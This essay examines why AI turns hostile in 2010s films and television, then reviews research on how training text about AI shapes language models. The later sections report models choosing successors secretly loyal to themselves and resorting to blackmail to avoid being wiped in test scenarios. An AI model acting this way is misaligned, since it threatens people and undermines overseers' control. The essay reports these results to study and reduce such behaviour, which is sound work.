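The hosts in *Westworld* have the strongest claim to awakened consciousness. Guests have abused them for decades, and a host could not resent that abuse if it felt nothing. If guests had been kinder, Dolores would probably not have harmed them. But some of the danger does not depend on feelings. A faulty update can make a robot shoot up a saloon whether or not it is conscious, and Dolores has a gun because Ford gave it to her.

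Samaritan seems indifferent to people rather than malicious, though its relentless hunt for Finch's friends can look like a grudge. When a pollster suspects election fraud, Finch persuades him that his figures were wrong, and Samaritan lets him live because he is no longer a threat. A machine that hated people would have had no reason to spare him. It is harder to judge whether Samaritan's goal was misspecified. The government wanted protection from terrorists and would have worded the goal accordingly, but Samaritan became the ruler that Greer wanted.

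### Counting films

A misspecified goal is the main explanation in three of the seven works up to 2015 (43 per cent) and in two of the five after that (40 per cent), so the table shows almost no change over the decade. However, reclassifying a single work could alter this result, since counting Samaritan as a misspecified goal would raise the earlier figure to 57 per cent.

More careful judgements wouldn't solve the problem, because the works in the table were chosen for their bearing on the debate about AI risk. Someone who picked films for their robot battles would find far more malice. Measuring a trend would take a random sample from a full list of AI films. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 50 per cent, a researcher would need about 93 films from each half of the decade. Whether that many exist depends on what counts as an AI film. *Threat, liberation and relationship*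 (Kurpicz-Briki, 2024) reports that a search for "artificial intelligence" on IMDb returned 735 hits in 2020. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) describes a search of the same site that ended up with 113 films from the whole history of cinema.

The closest thing to a systematic answer comes from a doctoral project at the University of Passau. Hammele, in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Film*, sorted 71 feature films from 1970 to 2020 by the structure of their plots. Hammele considered only Western films and left out cyborgs and alien robots. Kurpicz-Briki gives the totals, which add up to 70:

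| Type of story | Films | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 29 | 15 in which the AI endangers society, 14 in which it endangers individuals |
| Liberation | 21 | 11 with an adult AI, 10 with a childlike one |
| Relationship | 20 | 13 romances, 4 friendships, 3 between parent and child |

The liberation stories, in which people want to imprison, reprogram or destroy an AI that deserves better, overlap with awakened consciousness. The threat stories could involve either malice or a misspecified goal. Hammele found that the machines in threat stories relied more on strength and resilience from the 1970s to the 1990s, and more on cunning, manipulation and networks in the 2010s. Ava and Samaritan fit the 2010s description, but it concerns how machines do harm, and a cunning machine may or may not be malicious.

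Two larger counts give even less information about motives. *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, an article in the newsletter Stat Significant, used a model trained to read more than 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia and decide whether each film had an AI character and whether it was friend or foe. The model classified about half of the AIs as villains, a share that has barely changed in seventy years. The article gives no error rate for the model. Peiro and colleagues ran 565 pages of synopses through software that groups passages by the words they share. The largest group, which they named "antagonist", made up 27 per cent of the passages the software could classify and came mainly from the *Terminator* series. Its typical words, such as "grab", "door", "gun" and "truck", describe chases and gunfights, which look much the same whatever the machine's motives.

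Murphy reached a similar conclusion after examining more than 50 films for the book *AI in the Movies*. Murphy wrote in The Conversation (2024) that fear of AI never goes away, though film-makers have questioned that fear more in recent decades and friendly machines have become more common.

### Why researchers set hatred and awareness aside

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short essay for the website Edge, Stuart Russell wrote that the main concern about AI was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He gave a mathematical reason why good decisions can be dangerous when they serve the wrong goal. When a machine maximises something that depends on only some of the things it controls, it will often push the rest to extremes. For example, a delivery van programmed only to minimise travel time would sacrifice any amount of safety to save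 a minute.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* argues that if a driverless car runs you over, it makes no difference to you whether the car was conscious.

Eden argued in 2016 that people expect machines to develop hostility, empathy or a need for freedom only because people have these traits. Nobody has explained how such traits would suddenly appear in a program, so Eden thought it safe to assume that they won't. A powerful machine without them could still be dangerous, because it would have no reason to spare anyone. Even a well-meaning machine could be indifferent to something essential and decide, for example, that everybody would be better off on hallucinogenic drugs. Eden's argument works well against the idea that a machine will become hostile for no reason, but it is weaker when the machine learns its behaviour from people.

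Consciousness still matters morally, even if it adds nothing to the danger. If the hosts in *Westworld* can suffer, the guests wrong them every day, even when the hosts harm no one. The worst thing in "White Christmas" happens to Joe's digital copy, who is no threat to anyone.

Screenwriters can also fairly answer that drama needs a character. The explainer *Is AI safety about systems becoming malevolent or conscious?* accepts that villainous motives make for compelling stories. Joss Whedon loved Ultron for being angry, and few people would pay to see a feature film about an unemotional machine minimising violent deaths. But the emotion doesn't have to come from the machine. In "Hated in the Nation", the bees feel nothing, and the drama comes from the detectives and the frightened public.

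Human misuse is the most serious omission, because it fits none of the three explanations. Garrett Scholes tells the bees what he wants, and they do it. Alignment, in the sense of a machine doing what its user wants, would make such a weapon more reliable. The remedies are restricted access, laws and fewer weapons. Anthis and colleagues cite an argument by Johnson and Verdicchio that people who debate AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with that of the humans who drive the harm. The argument applies to the bees and to Baymax without his care chip, but it explains little about Clu, whose maker wanted nobody dead.

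### Hostile machines as training text

A language model like ChatGPT could pick up hostile behaviour without a villain's feelings or a badly worded goal. The text it learns from includes novels, film reviews and plot summaries in which machines turn on their makers, and it might behave the same way when somebody tells it that it is an AI. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) notes that engineers train models on large amounts of fiction, and that the impact of this fiction is not yet understood.

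Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the danger as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a model is trained on claims that powerful AIs tend to be misaligned and then behaves like the AIs described. Developers could filter out such text, but a model trained without any material on AI risk would be less useful to people trying to reduce that risk.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test of how training text about AI affects a language model's choices in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four versions of a small model from scratch, changing only the text about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with documents about AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one version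 and well for the other. These included news articles, science fiction passages and film plot summaries. Each version then answered 4,174 questions by choosing between two actions, such as building a successor loyal to its developers or one secretly loyal to itself. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions but not the rest.

| What the model read | Bad choices in situations like those in the added documents | Bad choices in the other situations |
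|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents clearly worked. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and with an instruction to be helpful and harmless, the version trained on them still made the bad choice 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary version. But when Tice and colleagues later trained all four versions on harmful medical advice, every one, including this one, began to give extreme answers on other subjects too.

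The evidence that hostile stories make models behave badly is weaker. The model that had read the bad documents chose badly 51 per cent of the time, about what random choice would produce. The documents had no effect in the other situations, and after assistant training the model that had read them behaved better than the ordinary one. Removing text about AI did help, but the filter removed far more than fiction. It deleted any document that named OpenAI or contained the term "RLHF", a method of training chatbots, as well as any that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "dangerous". It flagged 9.3 per cent of the main training text, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing the stories.

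Tice and colleagues also tested fiction as a remedy, using 5,219 out-of-copyright stories rewritten to include a kindly AI, among them a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast artificial companion. The stories helped much less than the documents about specific dilemmas. One likely reason is that most of a novel is about scenery and other characters. Another is that a small model may not generalize from a story about rafting down the Mississippi to decisions about its own shutdown.

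In 2025 Anthropic reported that its own and other companies' models sometimes resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios. In one, a model reads in company emails that an executive called Kyle plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic's safety training had covered conversations but not this sort of independent work, so the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on. They think it took the emails for the opening of a dramatic story and played the AI's part. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports that explanation.

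They then trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have, and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. They also described the AI's reasons for its actions. This may be why they worked better than the rewritten classics, though Anthropic's models were also more capable.

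Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. Anthropic was firmer in public. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* quotes the company attributing the behaviour primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments don't establish that, because the researchers added positive stories about AI but did not compare models trained with and without the hostile ones. The added stories reduced the bad behaviour, but that doesn't show that hostile stories caused it. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas also reduced it sharply, though the conversations contained no fiction about AI.

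Very little of this research concerns the films of the 2010s. The filter that Tice and colleagues used lists 32 fictional machines, and the three they give as examples are HAL 9000, Skynet and GLaDOS, the last from a 2007 video game. Neither team measured the effect of any single film. To find out whether Ultron has influenced a language model, researchers would have to train two matching models, one without the scripts, reviews and fan pages about him, and compare how they behave. They might well find no difference, because one film is such a small part of the training text.
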